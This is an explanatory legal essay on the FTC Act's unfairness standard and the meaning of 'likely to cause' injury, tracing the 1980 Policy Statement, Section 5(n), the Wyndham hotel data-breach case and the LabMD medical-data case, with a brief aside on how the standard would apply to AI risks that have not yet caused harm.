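# Risk of Future Harm as Legal Injury: LabMD, Wyndham and Action Against AI Risks Before Anyone Is Hurt

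## What makes a business practice unfair under US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the federal agency that protects consumers and polices competition across most of the economy. Its main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Since 1994, the FTC has been allowed to call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers." This test is easier to apply when people have already lost money than when a danger has not yet hurt anyone. In cases of the second kind, the FTC, its in-house judge and the federal courts have disagreed about what "likely" means.

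### Unfairness and deception

A company can break Section 5 through unfairness or deception. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means, roughly, that it matters to the consumer's choice. The agency does not have to prove separately that the misled customers were harmed. A furnace company that advertises untested furnaces as safety-tested is open to a deception claim even if every furnace works perfectly.

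A business practice can be unfair without any false statement, but it must cause injury or be likely to. According to *LabMD v. FTC*, a 2017 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, the FTC's early data security cases rested on broken promises. The first, settled in 2002, was against the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had revealed the email addresses of Prozac users on a mailing list. From 2005 the FTC also argued that poor security was unfair whatever the company had promised. That let it pursue companies that had said nothing about their security, but it now had to show actual or likely injury.

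### How the FTC brings a case

Section 5 covers most businesses run for profit, though Congress exempted banks, airlines and a few other industries that have their own regulators. FTC investigations usually start out of public view. If the FTC suspects unfairness or deception, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, to obtain documents, testimony, physical items and written answers. A company that objects can petition the Commissioners, who head the agency. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand.

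Once the Commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can bring a case in the agency's own tribunal or in court. In the tribunal, they issue a complaint, and FTC lawyers known as complaint counsel prosecute it in a trial before an administrative law judge (ALJ), who works inside the agency. Either side can appeal the ALJ's decision to the Commissioners, who issued the complaint and can replace the judge's decision with their own.

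An outside court becomes involved only after that. A company under an FTC order can petition the federal court of appeals for any place where it resides, does business or used the practice in question. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the appeals judges must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them, but the Supreme Court has held many times that courts ultimately decide what "unfair" means.

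Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go directly to federal district court to seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. This wording refers to when the violation occurs, which may not be when anyone is injured. A company that plans to start selling a dangerous heater next month may be about to violate Section 5, while one that has sold the heater for years without an accident may already be violating it if injury is likely.

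A company sued by the FTC often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to reject the case early because the facts alleged, even if true, break no law. The judge assumes the FTC's factual allegations are true and decides only the legal question. Other companies can learn a good deal about the law from the ruling, but it doesn't establish whether the defendant did what the FTC alleged.

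A company can also settle by agreeing to a consent order, in which it accepts binding terms without admitting liability and gives up its right to go to court. If it later violates the order, it faces civil penalties. No court has tested the legal theory behind such a settlement, so a consent order shows what the FTC was willing to allege and what one company was willing to accept. When the FTC wins a contested order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice, but since 1994 Congress has not let it do so based on a consent order.

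### The 1980 Policy Statement on Unfairness

Congress deliberately left "unfair" vague, since any list of bad practices would soon have gone out of date. The FTC defined the term case by case, and by 1964 it had arrived at three factors: whether a practice injures consumers, whether it violates established public policy, and whether it is unethical or unscrupulous. These factors gave the agency broad discretion. In a 2003 paper, the FTC conceded that during the 1970s it had misused its unfairness authority to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress.

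In June 1980 two senators, Wendell Ford and John Danforth, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how it understood its authority over unfair practices. The FTC replied that December with its Policy Statement on Unfairness, signed by five Commissioners. They made consumer injury the primary concern and said it could support a finding of unfairness by itself. To do so, the injury had to be substantial, it could not be outweighed by the benefits of the practice, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The Commissioners also dropped unethical conduct as a separate ground, noting that the agency had never relied on it alone.

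The definition of "substantial" matters most for harm that has not happened yet. The Commissioners wrote that they were "not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms." They said that most cases would involve lost money and that emotional distress would not ordinarily count. But they accepted that "unwarranted health and safety risks" could make a practice unfair. Their example was a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Their account of the case mentions the danger but does not mention any child being injured.

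The Commissioners then qualified the sentence about trivial and speculative harm in a footnote. They wrote that an injury may be substantial when many people each suffer a small harm, or when a practice "raises a significant risk of concrete harm." A $5 overcharge, for example, is trivial for one customer but adds up to $5 million across a million customers. For harm that might be called speculative, the footnote requires that the risk be significant and the harm concrete. The Commissioners put no number on "significant," and they did not explain whether a very grave harm could make a small risk significant.

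In the statement, the Commissioners also showed restraint about technical risks. They noted that the FTC had earlier turned down a petition for a rule on fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants, because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe. They added that FTC action might not be appropriate where another agency has primary responsibility for a health or safety matter.

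### How Congress wrote the test into law

The 1980 statement was a letter to two senators, and a later Commission could have changed its mind. U.S. Congress, in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*, made the limits binding by adding Section 5(n). Under it, the FTC has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless three conditions hold:

- The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers."
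- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Congress also barred the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness, though the agency may still consider it as evidence. Injury is therefore the only one of the three 1964 factors that can still be the primary basis. An agency that wants to act before anyone is harmed must rely on the words "is likely to cause."

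Those words do not appear in the three tests of 1980. They were already in the Senate's version of the bill, the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1993*, which Danforth and two others sponsored. The footnote's phrase, "significant risk of concrete harm," is in neither the bill nor the final Act. Congress may have thought "likely" meant the same thing in fewer words, or it may have wanted a stricter standard.

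The committee reports do not settle the matter. In *Complaint Counsel's Corrected Appeal Brief*, Sheer, VanDruff and colleagues (2016) argued for the FTC's staff that Congress meant to keep the footnote. They cited a 1993 Senate report that described the provision as "intended to codify" the principles of the 1980 statement, and a 1994 conference report that described it as derived from that statement. The Senate report also kept the language about unwarranted health and safety risks. The FTC's administrative law judge had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same Senate report. The report's explanation of "substantial" covers a small harm to many consumers and a greater harm to a few but leaves out significant risk, which the judge took to mean that Congress had considered the idea and rejected it.

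Neither inference is very strong. A committee can codify a document's principles without adopting every footnote, and it can omit a phrase without rejecting it. The legislative history somewhat favors the staff's reading, since a report that still accepts safety risks is hard to read as rejecting risk altogether. But the history doesn't establish how large a risk must be, and the only guidance in the enacted text is the word "likely."

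The word "unless" creates a further uncertainty. Congress listed what the FTC must show but did not say that showing it would be enough. Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki (2018), in *The Eleventh Circuit Limits the FTC's Authority to Challenge Practices as "Unfair"*, note that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had remarked that the three conditions "arguably" might not be the only ones. That remark was a dictum, meaning that the result did not depend on it, so it does not bind later courts. The Eleventh Circuit later went further and wrote that a practice must also be unfair under a well-established legal standard, such as the law of negligence.

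### The three parts at work

A case that the Commissioners cited in 1980 shows how the elements of the unfairness test work together. Servicemen from the Holland Furnace Company would take apart a customer's furnace and refuse to reassemble it until the customer agreed to buy services or replacement parts. A federal appeals court dealt with the case in 1961, long before Section 5(n), but the conduct fits the modern test well.

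The injury is substantial because customers pay for things they did not want. This is the usual kind of harm in an unfairness case, and nobody has to predict it because it has already happened.

In a sense, the customers could have avoided the injury by hiring an independent engineer to advise them before they let the serviceman in, or by suing the company afterward. The Commissioners recognized in 1980 that almost any injury is avoidable in this sense, and that such measures may be too expensive to be practical for individual consumers. What matters is whether people had a reasonable chance to protect themselves, and a homeowner whose furnace is in pieces on the basement floor has little chance to do so.

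The remaining question is whether the practice has benefits that outweigh the harm. Furnace inspections are useful, and the FTC's case would be weaker if its rule made honest inspections more expensive. The Commissioners said they would consider a remedy's burdens on society as well as on the company, including paperwork, regulatory burdens and weaker incentives to innovate. But refusing to reassemble the furnace gives customers nothing of value, and banning that refusal would cost an honest company very little.

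Now suppose the company installs its furnaces properly and charges a fair price, but uses a cheap valve that will fail in one home out of every 100,000 and kill the family with carbon monoxide. No valve has failed yet. Homeowners cannot see the defect, so they cannot reasonably avoid it. The expected harm also far outweighs the benefit of the cheaper valve, which saves $2 per furnace. If we value the loss of a family at $10 million, for illustration, a one in 100,000 chance of that loss is an expected loss of $100 per furnace.

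The FTC would win on both of those points but could still lose on the first part of the test, because the injury is extremely unlikely for any given family.

### What "likely" leaves open

The central question is whether "likely" sets a minimum probability or whether a large enough harm can make up for a small chance. On the "probable" reading, injury has to be probable before the FTC can act, however grave it would be. The agency would compare the $100 with the $2 only after meeting that requirement. On the "significant risk" reading, probability and magnitude count together from the start, so a deadly defect may qualify at odds far too low for a minor one.

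The FTC adopted the second reading in its case against the medical laboratory LabMD, and relied on an earlier case about a tractor defect with a risk of "less than .001 percent," as Mondaq (2016), a legal news site, reported. Critics such as TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, objected that the FTC staff's theory would not require the agency to prove any particular likelihood of harm.

It also matters whose injury has to be likely. If the company in the example sells a million furnaces, about ten families will die, and at least one almost certainly will. Section 5(n) refers to injury to "consumers," in the plural, so even someone who reads "likely" as "probable" could call this practice likely to cause injury. That argument doesn't work for a single event that has a 1% chance of happening and would hurt a million people at once. The expected number of victims is far larger, at 10,000,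 but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt.

Many of the gravest harms that people fear from AI have not happened, and nobody can estimate their probability with much confidence. If "likely" means probable, the FTC could not call a practice unfair because of these harms until the danger was well advanced. If a harm's severity can make up for its low probability, the agency could step in much earlier, but it could also stop practices that would never have injured anyone.

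## FTC v. Wyndham: hotel data breaches and foreseeable harm

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham Worldwide's network three times between April 2008 and January 2010 and stole guests' payment card details. The FTC sued over the company's weak security, and in 2015 the Third Circuit let its unfairness claim go ahead. Thieves had already run up millions of dollars in fraudulent charges, so the FTC did not have to predict injury. But the judges also commented on harm that has not happened yet, and the FTC later used those comments in its case against LabMD.

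### The three break-ins

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel had a computer system that handled reservations and payments and stored guests' names, addresses and card numbers. According to the FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2012), Wyndham set the password rules for these systems, and only Wyndham had administrator access to them. The systems connected to Wyndham's corporate network, much of which was in a data center in Phoenix, Arizona.

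The FTC alleged basic security failings. Wyndham had no firewalls separating the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. Some hotels stored card numbers in plain text. The user ID and password for remote access to one hotel's system were both "micros," the name of the company that had developed the system. Wyndham also let a Phoenix hotel stay connected even though it knew the hotel's system ran on software whose vendor had stopped issuing security updates more than three years earlier.

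Hackers got into that Phoenix hotel's local network in April 2008. The next month they tried to take over an administrator account on Wyndham's network by repeatedly guessing user IDs and passwords. Their wrong guesses locked employees out of their accounts, including 212 accounts in one instance. Such lockouts are a well-known sign of an attack. Wyndham traced them to two computers on its network, but it had no adequate inventory of its machines and could not physically find the two computers. Wyndham took almost four months to realize that hackers had broken in. The hackers reached the systems of 41 hotels, compromised more than 500,000 card accounts and sent hundreds of thousands of card numbers to an internet domain registered in Russia.

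In March 2009, about six months after Wyndham discovered this breach, hackers returned through a service provider's administrator account. They again used malware that copied card data from the hotels' computers during transactions. Wyndham had not been checking for it, and learned of the breach in May only because guests had complained about fraudulent charges. Hackers broke in once more in late 2009, and a card issuer alerted the company. The first of these two breaches exposed roughly 50,000 more card accounts, and the second roughly 69,000.

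In total, the FTC alleged that hackers had compromised more than 619,000 card numbers and caused more than $10.6 million in fraud losses. It said some of the fraudulent charges were never reimbursed, and that people lost access to their money or spent time sorting out their accounts. The FTC wrote that Wyndham's conduct "has caused and is likely to cause" substantial injury, which covers both alternatives in Section 5(n). But every harm it listed in that passage had already happened.

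### The district court refuses to dismiss

The FTC sued in June 2012 in Arizona, and the case moved to New Jersey at Wyndham's request. Besides unfairness, the FTC alleged deception, because Wyndham's online privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices," encryption and firewalls. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing the lawsuit to punishing a furniture store because burglars had robbed it and gone through its files.

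Wyndham also argued that the theft of card data can never substantially injure consumers. It noted that federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50 and that the major card brands waive even that, so consumers could avoid any loss by asking their card issuer to reverse the charges.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2014), Judge Esther Salas of the District of New Jersey rejected these arguments. The FTC had alleged that consumers were not reimbursed for some charges, and at this stage she had to accept that as true. Whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the loss depended on facts that nobody had yet established. To explain "substantial" injury, Salas quoted a 1985 appeals court decision that repeated the FTC's 1980 footnote, including the words "a significant risk of concrete harm." She did not have to apply those words,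 since the FTC had alleged actual fraud.

That allegation also let Salas distinguish *Reilly v. Ceridian*, an earlier case that might otherwise have helped Wyndham. The Third Circuit had thrown out that private lawsuit over a hacked payroll company because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone misused their data, whereas the FTC had alleged misuse. Salas left open how she would have ruled on a breach that led to no known fraud.

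Salas stressed that she was not deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law, and that her ruling did not give the FTC a "blank check" to sue every business that hackers attack. She then allowed Wyndham to appeal the unfairness ruling before trial.

### Who answers for a hacker's crime

Wyndham's appeal was the first appellate test of the FTC's cybersecurity enforcement, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's commentary *Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission’s Authority to Regulate Cybersecurity* (2015). The court had agreed to consider whether the FTC's unfairness power covers cybersecurity and, if so, whether Wyndham had fair notice that its practices might be unfair. Wyndham also argued, in the last part of its opening brief, that the FTC had not alleged a substantial, unavoidable injury. The judges declined to address that argument because they had not agreed to hear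 it.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit had to discuss injury because Wyndham claimed that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business itself is a victim of criminals. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote for a unanimous panel that Wyndham had offered no authority for this principle and that the judges could think of none.

Ambro first quoted a footnote from *International Harvester*, the FTC's 1984 decision about a tractor defect, in which the agency said it may bring unfairness claims over likely as well as actual injury. He added that Section 5(n) itself "expressly contemplates" that conduct can be unfair before anyone is hurt, since it covers a practice that "is likely to cause" injury.

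More important, in his view, a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else is the more direct cause. He relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under its rule, if conduct is negligent because a third person might act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the negligence, even if the act is a crime. For example, a parking attendant who leaves the keys in customers' cars cannot blame a theft entirely on the thief, because the possibility of theft made it careless to leave them there.

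The rule fits data security well. Companies use passwords and firewalls to keep intruders out, so going without them is careless precisely because someone might break in. Wyndham did not argue that the attacks were unforeseeable, and Ambro wrote that this argument would have been especially implausible for the second and third attacks.

But a foreseeable harm is not necessarily a likely one. A shop owner can foresee a burglary this year even if the odds are one in fifty. Under the rule that Ambro cited, foreseeability helps decide whether a careless company is responsible for a criminal's acts, not how probable an injury must be before the FTC can call a practice unfair. Ambro discussed both subjects in one paragraph, which makes them easy to confuse. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*, another law firm's commentary, says the Third Circuit held Wyndham liable for practices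 that were likely to cause injury where the harm was "foreseeable." The court did not hold Wyndham liable, and it never defined "likely."

Wyndham also warned that if the FTC won, it could regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that are slow to sweep up banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left so many peels around that 619,000 customers fell. His reply depends on the customers having already fallen, and it is much less clear how to treat a supermarket with peels on the floor but no accidents.

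The FTC argued that guests could not have protected themselves, partly because Wyndham's privacy policy misled them about its security, and the judges found this plausible. They left open whether guests could have avoided the injury if Wyndham had made no promises. A company that is candid about its weak security might therefore have a better defense than Wyndham did.

The Wyndham opinion also bears on the word "likely" in Section 5(n). Wyndham argued that Congress would not have passed specific data security laws if the FTC already had general power over the subject. The judges answered that those laws gave the FTC duties and powers that Section 5 does not. For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires the agency to set standards for financial institutions to prevent unauthorized access that "could result in substantial harm or inconvenience." The judges said this relieved the FTC of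 some of the burdens of Section 5(n). Their comparison suggests that "likely" requires more than a possibility of harm, but it doesn't show how much more.

### Fair notice and the cost-benefit test

The Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law that does not give them fair notice of what it forbids. Wyndham complained that the FTC had never specified which security measures Section 5 requires. It said it was entitled to know the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty." Courts apply this strict standard when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, because companies may find it hard to predict which reasonable reading the agency will choose.

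Wyndham had undermined this argument itself. It did not want the judges to defer to the FTC, so it had told the courts seven times that the agency had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The judges accepted this and reasoned that if courts were to interpret the statute for themselves, Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute means but not of what the FTC thinks it means. A civil law that regulates economic activity fails this easier test only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all."

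The judges held that Section 5(n) was clear enough because a company can tell from it that a cost-benefit analysis is required. The company has to consider "the probability and expected size of reasonably unavoidable harms to consumers" at its current level of security, and what stronger security would cost consumers.

Suppose a hotel chain could fix a security flaw for $200,000, which it would pass on to its guests. If the flaw creates a 10% chance of a breach that would cost guests $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the chain should fix it. At a 1% chance, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the repair is not worthwhile. But if the chance is 1% and the breach would cost guests $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million again. A pure cost-benefit analysis sets no minimum probability of harm, because a large enough potential loss can justify the repair even when a breach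 is very unlikely.

The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases, but thought a company has fair notice as long as it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair. Wyndham's case was not borderline, since the FTC accused it of having no firewalls at all at critical points, rather than weak ones. And after hackers had broken in twice, the judges said, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find against the company.

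Wyndham could also have learned from the FTC's earlier work. In 2007 the agency published a guide for businesses that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt investigation of security incidents. Its 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched five of its allegations against Wyndham. The judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 specifically requires. They found the complaints more helpful because they showed which practices the Commissioners believed were unfair. The judges acknowledged that it may have been unfair to expect companies in 2008 to read FTC complaints, but they relied partly on the fact that Wyndham did not claim to have been unaware of them.

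A company that creates a new kind of risk may have had no earlier incidents, official guide or similar complaint to learn from. It would then have a stronger fair notice argument than Wyndham had, but it could still lose, because the judges looked first to the statute and did not say that any of these warnings was essential.

### The settlement

Wyndham settled on December 9, 2015, less than four months after losing the appeal. The District of New Jersey's *Stipulated Order for Injunction* (2015) required the company to run a security program for card data for 20 years and pay for independent annual assessments against the card industry's security standard. Hackers had used a hotel's network to reach Wyndham's own, so the assessors had to check whether Wyndham treated the hotels' networks as untrusted or had confirmed that they were secure. If an assessment found full compliance, the order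 generally treated Wyndham's program as adequate for the next year.

The order contained no fine and no admission that Wyndham had broken the law. In the FTC's announcement, its chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, said that the court rulings had "affirmed the vital role the FTC plays" in data security. The rulings came without a trial, and no court ever decided whether Wyndham's security failed the cost-benefit test, which the appeals judges had expressly left "for another day."

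### Holding and dictum

The Third Circuit held that the FTC's unfairness power can cover data security and that Wyndham had fair notice. The first holding required the judges to reject Wyndham's claim that a business cannot be acting unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime, so that rejection is part of the ruling and binds federal district courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. In those courts, a company cannot defeat an unfairness claim just by showing that a criminal did the final damage.

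The judges did not have to decide how specifically a company must foresee a crime, because Wyndham did not contest the point. The hackers also used Wyndham's own network to steal from its hotels' guests. The ruling therefore gives weaker support for holding a company responsible when the criminal, the victim and the means of attack are all further removed from its business.

The Third Circuit's remark that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured is dictum, because the judges would have reached the same result without it. The FTC had alleged $10.6 million in actual fraud, and the judges had refused to consider whether it had alleged enough injury. Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar, nevertheless wrote on the blog TeachPrivacy that the court "held" that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured, and the publisher's summary printed with the opinion at 799 F.3d 236 lists the remark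 among the points of law. Likely injury can count even without a precedent, since Section 5(n) already covers conduct that "is likely to cause" injury.

The harder question is how likely the injury must be. Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal, Finds Unfair Data Security Practices*, a law firm's account, reports that in its 2016 LabMD decision the FTC relied partly on the words "probability and expected size" to support the "significant risk" reading. The FTC's best argument is that these words were part of the judges' reasoning. The judges found that Wyndham had fair notice because Section 5(n) calls for a cost-benefit analysis. A company has to do that analysis before a breach, when it can only estimate the chance and size of the harm.

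A defender of the "probable" reading can reply that the judges were describing Section 5(n) as a whole. Nothing in the opinion rules out that reading, which applies the injury requirement before any weighing of benefits. Wyndham's guests had already suffered fraud, so the judges had no reason to ask whether a large but improbable harm would meet that requirement. Their wording fits the FTC's reading better, but it is weak authority for a case in which nobody has been hurt.

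## LabMD before the FTC: two readings of “likely”

LabMD was a small medical laboratory in Georgia that tested patients' samples for cancer and other conditions. In August 2013 the FTC accused it of unfair data security practices. Unlike in Wyndham, where guests had suffered millions of dollars in fraud, the FTC could not name any LabMD patient who had lost money. *FTC v. LabMD*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2015), says this was the agency's first data security case to allege a risk of substantial injury when nobody had reported any concrete injury.

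The FTC therefore had to rely much more heavily on the words "is likely to cause." D. Michael Chappell, the agency's administrative law judge, dismissed the case in November 2015 because he took "likely" to mean "probable." The Commissioners reversed him in July 2016 and held that a "significant risk" is enough.

### How the patient file got out

LabMD tested samples that doctors sent in, so many patients did not know it existed. It took in roughly $4 million a year and held records on more than 750,000 people. It had never run a test for about 100,000 of them, according to Sheer and colleagues, the FTC staff lawyers who prosecuted the case.

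In 2005 or 2006, the file-sharing program LimeWire was installed on the computer of LabMD's billing manager. Anyone on LimeWire's network could search for and copy the files that other users shared from their computers. Most people wanted music and movies, but the billing manager had set the program to share her whole "My Documents" folder, which contained more than 950 files.

One of them was an insurance report from June 2007, which the lawyers called the 1718 file. It listed about 9,300 patients with their birth dates, Social Security numbers, insurance policy numbers and codes for the tests they had taken, including some for HIV, hepatitis and prostate cancer. The file was available for at least 11 months on a network with two to five million users at any given time. LabMD removed LimeWire in May 2008, after an outside firm told it about the leak, but never informed the patients.

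The staff argued that LabMD could have prevented this at little or no cost. A setting in Windows would have stopped employees from installing programs. One employee used the password "labmd" from 2006 to 2013. LabMD did not have its servers tested for weaknesses until 2010, when the test cost $450 and found 32 vulnerabilities on a single server.

### Tiversa and the Sacramento papers

The outside firm was Tiversa, a security company that searched file-sharing networks for leaked documents. Its employee Richard Wallace had found and downloaded the 1718 file. According to TechFreedom, which supported LabMD in the case, Tiversa offered to fix the problem for a fee and turned the matter over to the FTC when LabMD refused to pay. Tiversa also claimed to have found LabMD's data at several other internet addresses, some of which belonged to known or suspected identity thieves. If that had been true,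 the FTC would have had good reason to call identity theft likely, even without a known victim.

Wallace had left Tiversa by the time of the trial, and he testified for LabMD after obtaining immunity from prosecution. According to TechFreedom, he testified that Tiversa regularly fabricated evidence that identity thieves had copied such files, to pressure companies into paying. Chappell believed him. According to the FTC's summary of the decision, the judge found Tiversa's evidence "unreliable" and "not credible" and gave it no weight. The staff had already stopped citing the disputed evidence and any expert opinions that depended on it.

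This left very little proof that anyone had seen the file. *FTC Holds Its Unfairness Claim Does Not Require Probable...*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that the record showed only that Tiversa had downloaded the file and shared the data with an academic researcher.

The staff also had evidence from Sacramento, where police in October 2012 searched the home of people they suspected of using someone else's identity to get utility services. They found LabMD payment records for about 600 people, along with copies of checks made out to the company. The suspects later pleaded no contest to identity theft. An FTC investigator ran the Social Security numbers through a commercial database and found that about 100 of them had more than one name attached. The staff's expert considered this a sign of identity theft, but Chappell refused to admit the results as evidence.

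The bigger problem was that the FTC had accused LabMD of poor computer security, and the thieves might have obtained the records on paper. Chappell found that LabMD did not begin scanning such records onto its network until January 2013, three months after the police search. Sheer and colleagues objected that he had misread the testimony. A former employee had said only that the scanning was under way when she left in January, and another witness said in early February that LabMD had already scanned three years of billing documents. Their objection casts doubt on his timeline, but it doesn't show that the thieves' copies came from LabMD's computers.

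### Judge Chappell's dismissal

Chappell thought the case failed at the first part of the unfairness test, so he did not decide whether LabMD's security was inadequate.

He started with the ordinary meaning of the words. Epstein Becker Green's *When Do Data Security Breaches Cause Substantial Consumer Harm* (2021), another law firm's account, quotes his conclusion that "likely" means "it is probable that something will occur," not that it is "merely possible." He cited a dictionary and the FTC's test for deception, which is whether a statement is "likely to mislead." He then looked at earlier unfairness cases and found none in which a company had been held liable without proof of actual harm.

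Chappell next applied this standard to the 1718 file. About seven years after the leak, the FTC's staff had not identified a single victim. They argued that people often don't know that a particular breach led to the theft of their identity. Chappell answered that this did not explain why the FTC, in its own investigation, had not found "even one consumer" who had been harmed. He also doubted that other people had found the file, because he thought they would have had to search for a term in its name, such as "insuranceaging."

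The staff had tried to fill the gap with two experts on identity theft, Rick Kam and James Van Dyke. Van Dyke presented consumer surveys from 2010 through 2013 in which between 11.8% and 30.5% of people notified of a data breach had experienced identity fraud, seven to eleven times the rate among other people. The staff's expert evidence also included an estimate that the Sacramento papers would lead to 164 cases of fraud among the 600 people listed, with losses of $36,277 and 2,497 hours.

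Chappell accepted that both men were qualified but discounted their estimates. Some of Kam's work relied on a survey that the judge thought was less reliable because of its methods, and the Sacramento figures mattered only if the papers came from LabMD's computers. Van Dyke's surveys have a different weakness as evidence about the 1718 file, because companies often send breach notices after criminals have deliberately stolen data, while the only proven recipients of this file were a security company and a researcher. JD Supra's *FTC Fails to Prove Case Against LabMD* reports that Chappell himself distinguished LabMD from a case in which hackers break into a store's customer database.

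The staff's broadest argument was that all 750,000 people in LabMD's records were likely to suffer injury, because its network was open to a future breach. Chappell replied that the evidence did not show how large this risk was or how probable a breach would be. To hold a company liable for a "theoretical" risk, he wrote, would require "unacceptable speculation." He also worried that, because some risk of harm is part of what makes conduct unreasonable, treating any risk as enough would let the FTC win just by proving that a company's security was poor. The injury requirement would then add nothing.

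The leak could have embarrassed patients even if no thief ever used their data, but Chappell held that embarrassment and similar subjective harms were not substantial injury without something more tangible. His holding was close to the FTC's 1980 Policy Statement, which said that emotional distress would not ordinarily count.

### The Commissioners' reversal

The FTC's staff appealed to the Commissioners, who could weigh the evidence afresh. In January 2014, the Commissioners had already refused LabMD's request to dismiss the complaint, writing that a company could cause or be likely to cause injury without any breach if its practices raised a "significant risk of concrete harm." The staff argued that this ruling had bound Chappell.

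Three Commissioners decided the appeal on July 29, 2016, with two seats vacant, and rejected the "probable" reading. They said the FTC should consider both how probable an injury is and how serious it would be, so a practice with a large potential injury may be unfair "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low" (quoted in Fenwick's *FTC Holds That Disclosure of Sensitive Medical Information Due to Lax Security*).

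The Commissioners also did not think the staff needed exact estimates of identity theft. Inside Privacy's *FTC: LabMD's Data Security Practices Violated the FTC Act*, a legal blog post, quotes them as saying that the evaluation "does not require precise quantification." They wanted "an overall understanding of the level of risk and harm." Sheer and colleagues had argued that nobody can calculate in advance how many people's records will leak, how far they will spread or how long they will stay exposed. They also cited the 1993 Senate report on Section 5(n), in which the committee accepted that costs and benefits sometimes cannot be quantified.

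The Commissioners did not require victims either. The FTC "need not wait for consumers to suffer known harm," Chairwoman Edith Ramirez wrote in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *FTC Expands Its Role in Cybersecurity*. The Commissioners judged the risk as it stood when LabMD left the file exposed, not by what came to light later. The staff had added that liability should not depend on luck, and that a company could otherwise escape it by hurriedly fixing its security once the FTC began to investigate.

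LabMD had also made victims harder to find. Patients who never learned of the leak could not connect a later theft to it. LabMD had destroyed the billing manager's computer during an attempted forensic examination, along with any record of who had downloaded the file.

This is a good answer to Chappell's demand for a victim, but later events are still evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose an expert had predicted in 2008 that a tenth of the 9,300 patients would become victims of fraud because of the leak. If a thorough search seven years later found none, the expert probably overestimated the risk. Finding none would be much weaker evidence if the search could not have found many victims anyway. Chappell thought the FTC's investigation should have found at least one, while the staff thought tracing them was practically impossible.

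The evidence on whether a thief could have found the file favored the staff more clearly. Their expert Clay Shields described three ways to find it without knowing its name:

- A user who found any one of the 950 shared files could browse all the others. One was called "W-9 Form," after a tax form that often contains a Social Security number. LabMD's own expert agreed that browsing worked this way.
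- A thief could search for files that normally sit in a computer's main folders. If they turned up, the owner had probably shared far more than intended.
- A search for PDF documents would bring up business files rather than songs and movies.

Wallace had also found the file in a routine search with ordinary software, so a criminal could have found it too. According to WilmerHale's summary of the opinion, the Commissioners concluded that the data was sensitive enough, and attractive enough to identity thieves, to create a significant risk of substantial injury. They said LabMD had left the file "freely available, for 11 months," according to an FTC press release reprinted in *FTC reverses ALJ in LabMD case, finds for itself* (2016).

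The Commissioners also found an injury that required no prediction. According to Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016), they found that LabMD's practices were likely to cause injury because of the risk of misuse, and that the practices had already caused injury because the exposure of medical data was harmful in itself. Both findings concerned the 1718 file, so the Commissioners did not need to decide whether weak security was unfair to the other 740,000 people in LabMD's records.

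The Cause of Action Institute, which represented LabMD, objected to the Commissioners' handling of the facts as well as the law. In *FTC Reverses Initial Decision in LabMD*, it complained that they had disregarded the findings of the one judge who had watched the witnesses testify. That complaint has some force on questions of credibility, but less on the meaning of "likely," which does not depend on any witness.

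### What the Commissioners relied on

The phrase "significant risk" comes from the 1980 footnote, and Sheer and colleagues found courts that had repeated it. Their most useful example was *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the phrase there 16 years after Congress passed Section 5(n). But fraudsters had already used Neovi's online check service to take money from strangers' accounts, so the judges did not have to decide whether a risk of loss would have been enough.

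The Commissioners also relied on *International Harvester*, the 1984 tractor case, which WilmerHale says they called "the quintessential unfairness case." Accidents there were very rare but could kill or disfigure, which strongly supports the idea that a grave harm can count even when its odds are very low. But the company's tractors had already injured people, and the FTC had calculated the odds from those accidents, so it didn't need to call the harm "likely."

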